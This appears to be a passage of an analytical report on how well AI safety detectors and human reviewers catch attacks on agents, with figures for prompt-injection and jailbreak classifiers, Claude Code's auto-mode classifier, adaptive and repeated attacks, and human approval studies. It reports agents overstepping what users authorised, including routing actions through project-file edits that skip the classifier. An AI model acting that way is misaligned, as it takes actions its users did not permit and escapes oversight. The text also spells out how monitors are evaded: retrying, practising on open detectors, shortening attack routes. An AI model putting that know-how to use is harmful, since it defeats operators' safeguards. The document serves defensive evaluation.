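|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts resemble attacks | Word-frequency model | 0.81 | 23% |
| Harmless prompts resemble attacks | DeBERTa | 0.73 | 35% |
| Ordinary prompt injections | Sentence-meaning model with hand-written rules | 0.73 | 6% |
| Ordinary prompt injections | RoBERTa with hand-written rules | 0.64 | 12% |

The reversal in the last two rows is fairly reliable because the results hardly changed between runs. DeBERTa's detection rate varied by about 19 percentage points between runs, so its lead in the first pair is less certain, and a 12% detection rate is poor whichever model leads.

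The study also included LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner built on ProtectAI v2, which did badly on agent outputs in Liu's tests. On ordinary prompt injections, LLM Guard did as well as anything Akinrele and Gowda trained, catching 33% at a false-positive rate of 5%. When the harmless prompts resembled attacks, it caught 0.3% at the same rate and none at 1%. The harmless prompts scored so high that any threshold high enough to let them through also let the attacks through.

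### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

Most of these detectors read a text and give it one score. The classifier that checks the agent's actions in Claude Code's auto mode judges twice, and Anthropic has published its errors after each stage, so the cost of removing false alarms is visible. An action passes through these steps:

1. Claude Code immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with actions covered by narrow permissions the user has already set. It suspends broad permissions, such as one for all shell commands, while auto mode is on.
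2. It also allows the agent to create and edit files inside the project folder, on the grounds that the user can inspect those changes later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, external services and files outside the project.
4. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't argue its way past the check, and the tool outputs, so that text planted by an attacker doesn't reach the classifier directly.
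5. In the first stage, a model answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs.
6. If the first stage flags the action, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. Only a second flag blocks the action.

The second stage does the job of the extra program at the end of the previous section, which dismissed false alarms before they reached a person. These are the figures Anthropic gave in March 2026, since when it has hardened the classifier:

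| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also cleared about 11% of the true alarms on the 52 real actions and 4% of those on the synthetic thefts. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, and the dangerous ones resemble the 52 real actions, the second stage would prevent about 800 false blocks over 10,000 actions and let through one more dangerous action.

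The second stage makes the check usable in long sessions. With 100 checked actions and independent errors, the first stage alone would almost certainly block at least one harmless action, while the two stages together would do so about a third of the time. That rate is tolerable because a false block usually requires only one retry.

Whether avoiding 800 interruptions justifies letting through one more dangerous action depends on the action. It probably does if the agent deletes a branch that someone can restore, but the interruptions might be preferable if the agent sends a customer database to a stranger. Anthropic advises against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

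The 17% miss rate corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do better or worse on those.

They were also cases where the agent overstepped on its own, not attacks. The synthetic thefts are closer to what an attacker would want, and the 5.7% miss rate is based on many more cases. But Anthropic generated the thefts, disguising many of them to some degree, and nobody revised a failed attempt in response to the classifier's decisions.

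In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to tidy up a set of proposed code changes, and the agent overwrites the history of those changes without being asked to. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

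### Why an independent test found 81% misses

Soon after Anthropic published its figures, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that auto mode had a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The test used 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but its limits weren't.

The requests covered four routine tasks in running software: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the researchers varied each task across four degrees of clarity in the wording, four sizes of target, from a single object to everything that matched a description, and two levels of risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, judged whether the user had authorised each action, and people verified its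 judgments.

Machine Heart also gives the overall counts, and the published rates imply how they divide between actions that the classifier checked and actions that skipped it:

| | Blocked | Checked and allowed | Never checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 27 | 64 | 51 | 142 |
| Authorised actions | 22 | 47 | 42 | 111 |

The 81% figure means that 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions went ahead. Of those 115, 51 never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder. When the usual command for a job was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Anthropic had assumed that edits in the project folder are low-risk because a user can review them, but an edit to a state file can take effect before anyone looks. The share of unauthorised actions that went ahead was highest in the task of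 clearing out stored files, at 92.9%.

Among the actions the classifier checked, it missed 64 of the 91 that the user hadn't authorised (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 that the user had (31.9%). It therefore blocked about 30% of unauthorised actions and 32% of authorised ones, so on these tasks a block was practically no evidence of whether an action was authorised.

It seems to have responded to the appearance of danger. It blocked 9.2% of authorised actions in low-risk settings and 34.8% in high-risk ones. A small, precise action on the wrong object doesn't look alarming, and it let through 94.4% of unauthorised actions on a single object, compared with 77.6% of those on the largest targets.

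Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, and this seems right. Anthropic tested excesses that someone had noticed in real work, most of which probably looked dangerous. The 128 requests put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so the classifier had to work out exactly what the user had permitted, and Anthropic itself says the classifier fails at this. These requests are equivalent to Shire and Kim's harmless look-alikes and raise both kinds of error for the same reason. Neither figure is a general miss rate. A team whose requests are vague and whose projects share infrastructure should expect a miss rate above 17%, while a team that gives exact instructions may have a lower one.

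The gap for file edits remains. The tests in *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) used a recent version of Claude Code in which file operations already allowed inside the working folder still skip the classifier. More people now rely on auto mode, which is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Jailbreak and misuse classifiers

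Jailbreak classifiers have lower reported rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers detect attempts to get help with a few very dangerous subjects, mainly chemical and biological weapons. Akinrele and Gowda write that one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output, and that the designers limited how strict the system could be to avoid refusing too many harmless requests.

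An early version of the classifiers withstood about 3,000 hours of attempts by human testers but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a revised version reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

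The successor, which Anthropic described in January 2026, refuses about 0.05% of real traffic. It has much the same structure as the action classifier in Claude Code. A check that uses little compute covers all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The successor judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions. That result is encouraging, but it isn't a detection rate, so it can't be plotted on the same curve as Liu's results.

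A false-refusal rate of 0.05% is an eighth of the false-alarm rate of Claude Code's two stages, and the subject matter probably explains much of the difference. Few ordinary conversations come close to chemical weapons, whereas a programming agent routinely deletes files and sends data for good reasons. An average over all traffic can also hide a concentration of errors. If 1% of conversations were about biology and all the false refusals fell on them, 5% of biology conversations would be wrongly refused.

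OpenAI's April 2025 system card for the o3 and o4-mini models gives a figure for a comparable monitor, a reasoning model that checks conversations for help with biological weapons. Human testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get such help and marked 309 conversations as unsafe. The monitor would have blocked all but four of them, or 98.7%. OpenAI noted that this figure doesn't account for people who reword a blocked request and try again, and said it would therefore continue to rely partly on human monitoring.

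## What is left of a detection rate when the attacker knows of the detector?

OpenAI's 98.7% figure doesn't account for attackers who learn from a blocked request. An adaptive attacker knows of the detector and changes the attack to evade it. A detection rate measured without adaptive attackers can fall substantially once they appear.

### A detection rate belongs to a set of attacks

A detection rate is an average over the attacks in a test. If a share w₁ of them are of one kind and the detector flags a share d₁ of that kind, and so on for the other kinds, then:

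d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

An average detection rate depends on how often each kind of attack appears in the test, and a real attacker can choose a different mix. For example, if an attacker used only the attacks on program code that Sheltron mostly missed, the detection rate would be 16% rather than Sheltron's average. The rate could be even lower if the attacker wrote something unlike anything in the test.

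Attack success rates have the same weakness. Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate close to zero on an older automated test of prompt injection in web browsers, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Professional testers then looked for new attacks in more complex web environments. When the model reasoned before acting, 31.5% of the new attempts succeeded without added safeguards, compared with 0.5% with them.

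That 0.5% was also measured on a fixed set of attacks. The testers had developed them against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, so they may not exploit weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that, without safeguards, the 31.5% fell to 3.70% for the later Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. This is progress against those attacks, but it doesn't measure what the same testers could achieve if they spent their time on Opus 5.

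### Ten detectors of adversarial examples

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors for image classifiers, taken from seven papers. Six were much less effective than researchers had believed, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Against an attacker who knew a detector's design and parameters, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

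Carlini and Wagner also designed attacks to mislead the classifier and evade the two detectors that had a 98% detection rate on handwritten digits. Every attack succeeded. On average, the attacker had to change the digit images only about 10% more than to mislead the classifier alone, and small colour photographs less than 5% more.

An attacker does not need the complete knowledge that Miller and colleagues thought unlikely. Carlini and Wagner also got past the detectors without knowing the detectors' parameters, using only what kind of detector each was and how its designers had trained it. Keeping the parameters secret therefore protects a detector less than one might hope.

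### Why a failed attack proves little

If testers attack a detector and fail, either the detector is strong or the attack was weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) describe a test for weak attacks in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They altered each defended classifier so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example within the allowed distance, then ran the attack from the original evaluation. If the attack can't find these examples, its failure against the original defence isn't evidence that the defence is strong.

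The attacks in 11 of 13 published evaluations failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11 defences in those evaluations with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

For detectors, they added a reversed version of the check, in which the attack has to find an image that the detector does flag. Without it, an attack that ignored the detector might pass. An operator who hires testers could do something similar by weakening a copy of the detector in a known way and seeing whether the testers notice. If they don't, their failure to beat the real detector is poor evidence that it is strong.

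### Tramèr's theorem

Researchers can also question a high detection rate without running an attack. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes of a certain size yields a classifier robust to changes half that size. After years of work on robust classifiers, researchers know roughly how good the best ones are, so they can check whether a claim about a detector is plausible.

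In the theorem, a detector is a system that either labels an image or rejects it. Let x be an original image, y its correct label and z an altered version, and let dist(x, z) be the distance between the two images. The detector is robust on x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It gives x itself the label y.
- For every z with dist(x, z) ≤ ε, it either gives z the label y or rejects it.

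Let β be the share of images on which the detector is not robust. Rejecting an unaltered image breaks the first condition, so a detector can't achieve a low β by rejecting everything. An ordinary classifier can't reject an image, so it is robust on x only if it labels every z within the distance as y.

The theorem is that any detector with a failure share of β at distance ε can be turned into a classifier with a failure share of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an input z as follows:

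1. It runs the detector on z. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
2. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, it returns a random label.

To prove the theorem, suppose that the classifier gives the wrong label to some z with dist(x, z) ≤ ε/2. There are three cases:

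- The wrong label came from step 1. The detector then accepted z and mislabelled it. Since z is within ε of x, the detector is not robust on x.
- The wrong label came from step 2. The detector then accepted and mislabelled some input u with dist(z, u) ≤ ε/2. The triangle inequality says that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so dist(x, u) ≤ dist(x, z) + dist(z, u) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector is therefore not robust on x.
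- The wrong label came from step 3. The detector then rejected every input within ε/2 of z. One of those inputs is x itself, so the detector rejected an unaltered image and is not robust on x.

The detector therefore fails on every image on which the classifier fails, and the classifier's failure share can't exceed β.

Error-correcting codes follow the same principle. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

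Step 2 makes the classifier far too slow to use. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is made up of 3,072 numbers. If each number can change by up to four brightness levels in either direction, the count of images to search has more than 2,900 digits.

But the construction needs no training data beyond what the detector already used. Tramèr argues that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. If he is right, a slow classifier with record robustness would be about as surprising as a fast one.

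He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if any point within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If computing time doesn't matter, detection is therefore easier than classification by only a factor of two in the distance.

### What fourteen detectors had claimed

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers reported a false-positive rate and a miss rate, which he combined with the classifier's ordinary error rate to get a lower limit on robust accuracy, the share of images on which the system is robust:

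robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + miss rate + ordinary error rate)

For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a miss rate of at most 19% and a false-positive rate of at most 20% on small colour photographs, with an ordinary error rate of 5%. These rates add up to 44%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The theorem then implies that a classifier could reach 56% against changes half as large. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

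The next table gives five of his comparisons, with each detector named after its designers.

| Detector | Images | Robust accuracy implied for a classifier | Best known classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (2018) | Handwritten digits | at least 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues (2018) | Small colour photographs | at least 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | Small colour photographs | at least 56% | 10% |
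| Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) | Large colour photographs | at least 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues (2019) | Small colour photographs | at least 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier far better than any then known. Either the designers had made a major, unreported breakthrough in classification, or their detectors were weaker than they thought. The theorem doesn't show which is true, but several of the detectors had already failed against stronger attacks.

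The inflated figures usually came from designers testing against a fixed set of attacks and treating the result as a rate for all attacks. Some tried adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. On handwritten digits, Raghuram and colleagues allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. With that much freedom, an attacker could swap one digit for another, and no detector could be expected to flag the swap.

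The theorem's prediction fits well when designers can prove robustness mathematically. In Tramèr's comparison, the best classifier with proven robustness had a robust accuracy of 39% at one distance, and the best such detector had 37% at twice that distance. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out good detectors. A robust classifier would give us one, and Tramèr notes that human vision suggests robust classification is possible. The theorem also concerns the worst input within a given distance, which an attacker with little time or skill may never find. A detector that fails on that input can still stop many such attackers.

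It also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and reflects what an attacker can do. Tramèr points out that this is a problem even for images, because a sticker-like patch is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and that measure doesn't satisfy the inequality. The problem is worse for prompts. We can count the edits that turn one prompt into another, but an attacker doesn't need to keep that number small, because two requests for the same thing may have no words in common.

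*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in experiments on language models, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve published defences tested. The original evaluations of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero. The study assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, so 90% is a reasonable guide to determined attackers but probably too pessimistic for casual ones.

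### When one undetected try is enough

An attacker can also succeed without learning anything about the detector, just by trying again. If each try has an independent probability d of being caught and a single undetected try is enough, the probability of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − d^k

Here d^k is the probability that the detector catches all k.

| Detection rate | Success after 1 try | After 14 tries | After 100 tries | Tries for at least an even chance |
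|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| 95% | 5% | 51% | 99% | 14 |
| 99% | 1% | 13% | 63% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 10% | 693 |

Against a detector that catches 95% of adversarial inputs, an attacker has an even chance of getting one through in an afternoon. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 5% over 100 tries, the detector would have to catch about 99.95%.

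The formula assumes that every undetected attack works. If the model resists nine in ten undetected attacks, each try against a detector that catches 95% of attacks succeeds 0.5% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries then drops from 99% to 39%.

### Repeated attempts in practice

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm, about 0.1% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on one attempt, and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for the earlier Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark.

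Anthropic also tested computer use, in which the model works through a graphical interface. An automated attacker had up to 200 attempts at each of 14 test cases. The table shows the results for models that reasoned before acting and had no added safeguards.

| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 10% |
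| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.7, computer use | 0.46% | 7% after 200 | 60% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 50% after 200 | over 99.9% |

These figures measure attack success, not detection, so the 0.1% for Opus 4.7 doesn't mean that a detector caught 99.9% of the attacks.

Rounding could account for the whole difference between the measured and predicted rates for Opus 4.7 on the Gray Swan benchmark. A single-attempt rate of 0.06% also rounds to 0.1%, and with that rate the formula gives about 6% after 100 attempts. The other gaps are too large to be explained by rounding, except the small one for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts.

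Those gaps probably arise mainly because some targets are much easier than others. In the computer-use test, only one of the 14 cases ever failed for Opus 4.7. The 0.46% rate matches 13 successes in 2,800 attempts, with 200 attempts per case. If that is how the rate arose, all 13 successes came from that one case, where about 6.5% of attempts worked. The formula spreads the same successes evenly over all the cases, so it predicts that most of them will eventually fail.

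An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than the formula predicts. In these tests, the differences between targets evidently mattered more than anything the attackers learned. This is somewhat reassuring for an operator with one well-protected system, but less so for an operator with thousands of different systems, because the attacker can look for the weak ones.

A newer result uses a different number of attempts. According to The Decoder, the success rate on a Gray Swan test after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts would rise to about 13% after 100. So a lower success rate after fewer attempts doesn't by itself show that a model is safer.

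The computer-use test also shows that an imperfect safeguard may do little against a persistent attacker. For Opus 4.8, the added safeguards reduced success on a single attempt from 7.14% to 5.11%, so they stopped about 28% of the attempts that would have worked. But after 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in eight of the 14 cases with the safeguards and in seven of the 14 without them. Anthropic found no statistically significant change and traced the extra case to one success in 200 attempts.

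If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 40% more tries on average to get past a safeguard of this strength. That delay is useful if the operator acts during it, such as by closing the attacker's account, but otherwise the attacker keeps going.

### Turning tries into money

Suppose that an operator closes an account as soon as the detector flags anything from it. An attacker who fails once then needs a new account for the next try. The average number of accounts per success is 1/(1 − d), and if each account costs c, the average cost of a success is:

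c/(1 − d)

The next table assumes that an account costs the attacker $5.

| Detection rate | Accounts per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | $12.50 |
| 95% | 20 | $100 |
| 99% | 100 | $500 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | $5,000 |

An attacker who cares only about money will stop when a success costs more than it is worth. If a success is worth $1,000 and each account costs $5, a detection rate above 99.5% makes the attack unprofitable. If accounts cost $50, for instance because the operator requires a verified payment card, a rate above 95% is enough. Making accounts ten times more expensive has the same effect on this attacker as cutting the miss rate to a tenth.

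If the operator closes an account at its first flag, an honest user who sends 1,000 messages has a 39% chance of losing the account, assuming a false-positive rate of 0.05% and independent false alarms. Waiting for three flags cuts that chance to about 1.4%, but it also gives the attacker up to three tries per account. At a detection rate of 95%, the attacker then has a 14% chance of success on each account. The attacker needs seven accounts per success on average instead of 20, and the cost of a success falls from $100 to $35.

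An operator could instead have a person confirm each alarm before closing the account. This protects honest users if the reviewer is reliable, but the attacker can keep using the account in the meantime unless the operator suspends it.

Closing accounts works best against jailbreaks, because the attacker has to use an account with the operator. In a prompt injection, the account belongs to the victim. The nearest equivalent is to block the website that the injection came from, but this costs the attacker little if a new page is free.

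The calculation also assumes that the attacker makes every attempt on the operator's system. Several prompt-injection detectors, including PIGuard, are open models that anyone can download. An attacker can practise on a private copy without alerting the operator, and pay for an account only once the attack is ready.

### When an attack has to pass several checks

Repetition can also favour the defender. If an attack has to pass n independent checks and one alarm is enough to stop it, its chance of success is:

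(1 − d)^n

Suppose an attack makes an agent take five actions, such as finding a file, opening it, copying its contents, connecting to an outside service and sending the data. A detector that checks each action and catches 60% of dangerous ones stops about 99% of these attacks, because the attack succeeds only if the detector misses all five actions, which happens 0.4^5 of the time, or about 1%.

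This calculation depends heavily on the checks failing independently. If one blind spot covers all five actions, an attack that passes the first check passes them all, and its chance of success is still 40%. Two different kinds of check, such as a scan of incoming text and a limit on where data can go, are more likely to fail independently than five runs of the same classifier. An attacker who understands both may still find a way past them.

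The attacker also chooses the route. If they can extract the same data in two actions instead of five, their chance of success rises from 1% to 16%. An operator should therefore count the checks on the shortest route to the harm, and some harms involve no checked action.

Both formulas apply if the attacker can repeat the whole attack. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, each with n checks, is:

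1 − (1 − (1 − d)^n)^k

If each of five checks has a detection rate of 60%, the attacker needs 68 attempts for an even chance of success, compared with two against a single check. Nearly every failed attempt also raises an alarm that the operator can act on. But each added check increases the chance of a false alarm.

### Retesting after a fix

Operators can also adapt. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming work. The attacks covered data theft, threats to safety and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository was public and what state its files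 were in.

Apollo then tested the new version on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

These figures are roughly consistent. Out of 1,000 attacks, the old version would miss 120 and catch 880. The new one would still miss about 60 of the 120 and would also miss about 18 of the 880, a miss rate of nearly 8%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need ten instead of six for an even chance of success.

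The held-out set shows that Anthropic did more than teach the classifier to recognise the attacks it had seen. The new misses suggest that it also did more than make the classifier stricter, since a lower threshold would normally still catch every attack that was caught before. But Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false alarms, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from flagging more harmless actions. It also doesn't give a miss rate for the held-out set alone, which would be more informative than a figure that includes the attacks used to improve the classifier.

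Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't a miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks were malicious and designed to find the classifier's weaknesses. The rate for an agent's ordinary mistakes could well be different. A real attacker may get past the classifier more than 7% of the time, because the held-out attacks came from the same company as the shared ones and probably resembled them, and Apollo ran the same set against both versions of the classifier. To find out how the new version performs against an adaptive attacker, Apollo would have to study that version and write new attacks against it.

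## How often do human reviewers catch a dangerous item?

Reviewers can release a real attack by mistake, so protection also depends on the reviewer catch rate, h, which is the share of dangerous items they review that they stop. In the largest controlled study of people approving an AI agent's actions, h was 13.6%.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic published the study in August 2026 as part of its case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was recording. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command did not run.

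The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
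| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out on his blog that it still lets 11% through. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, which brought the combined total to 943, or 89.6%.

As the table shows, the testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5.2% of those that it allowed. The two rates would have been about the same if the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The gap probably exists because some commands look more dangerous than others to both people and software.

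Multiplying the two miss rates, as if the mistakes were independent, predicts a combined figure of 90.5%. The actual figure, 89.6%, is close only because the testers stopped so little. If the pattern stayed the same, a more careful reviewer who caught 60% of the commands that the classifier blocked would catch only about 21% of the commands that it missed. A person who reviews every action therefore catches a smaller share of the detector's misses than the person's overall catch rate suggests.

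The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If testers who approve quickly also get through more prompts, part of the drop reflects which testers reached the later prompts.

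The study has other limits. A company ran it to support its own product decision, and the study doesn't report how often the reviewers or the classifier wrongly flagged harmless commands. A classifier could have scored 100% by blocking every command. Blocking too much is unlikely to explain this classifier's score, though, because it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier tests.

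The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad approval, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. They also knew less than a real user would about what the agent was supposed to do. This hardly matters when a command is clearly dangerous, but it could matter a lot in cases like those of Ji and colleagues, where the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it checked. A user who knows which files they meant might well do better than the classifier in those cases.

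The 13.6% is the rate at which people noticed danger unaided while doing something else. Its main limit here is that it doesn't measure how people judge alarms, because no detector had flagged these prompts and the dangerous command arrived in the same form as every other request.

### People who did get a warning

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing alarms. The researchers gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or replying to email, and an AI agent to help, which they had compromised in every task. One group saw a single notice about risks at the start, another saw a reminder beside every answer, and a third had to dismiss an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output.

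Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual and counted "unsure" as a yes. The yes rate was 8.6% with the notice, 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Interrupting people with the alert roughly tripled the rate compared with the notice, but three-quarters still reported nothing unusual. Only 17.2% with the alert and 2.7% with the notice could describe what had gone wrong.

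These figures measure how often people noticed a problem, and someone who notices a problem may still go ahead. The alerts were also more trustworthy than most, because every task contained an attack. In a real system, people would have dismissed many false alarms before the first true one. The comparison between groups is also less reliable because the paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, while its tables give groups of 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of 14.1% fits the group sizes in the tables.

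Like Anthropic's testers, these participants were busy with another task. One said they hadn't noticed any alerts because they were concentrating on solving problems. Someone whose only job is to judge alarms should do better.

### What users approve in everyday work

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. A rejected plan is usually not dangerous, as the user may prefer another approach. Still, the contrast suggests that people do read and refuse requests when the requests are few and each one affects the result they care about.

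Many users turn off some or all of Claude Code's permission prompts, so they don't review the actions those prompts would have shown them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who do riskier work may prefer to approve each step. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

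In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet or outside services and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were almost as likely (61%) to say they often approve some type of action without close review.

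Knowing about the risks didn't help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, so the percentages are rough. Still, a simple lack of awareness seems unlikely to explain the low catch rates.

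### A browser game with 409,000 decisions

People catch far more when they are looking for attacks. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and across more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about one in three of them.

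| Type of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction of files or settings | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Reading passwords and other files outside the task | 35.0% |

The threat players missed most often was a routine-looking command that ran a script stored in the project. They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the game's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Across three threats of this kind, the average miss rate was 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run outside code.

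Players blocked safe commands as well as threats. They blocked one harmless settings change 59% of the time and a routine clean-up of old files 45% of the time. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

The game is an informal source. Its results come from its designer, and its players chose to take part after it attracted attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Some presumably played more than once. The players also knew that threats were coming, and Wauters warns that real threats are much rarer. The game is more useful for comparing kinds of threat than for estimating a catch rate at work. The gap between its 66% and Anthropic's 13.6% fits what psychologists have found about rare targets, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to rarity.

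### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the best-known experiment, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target. The participants missed it 7% of the time when it was in half of the images and 30% of the time when it was in 1% of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which recounts the experiment, lists later studies that found the same effect in searches of baggage X-rays, mammograms and driving scenes.

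*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The figures for professionals don't isolate the effect of rarity, because some cancers and weapons are hard to see however common they are.

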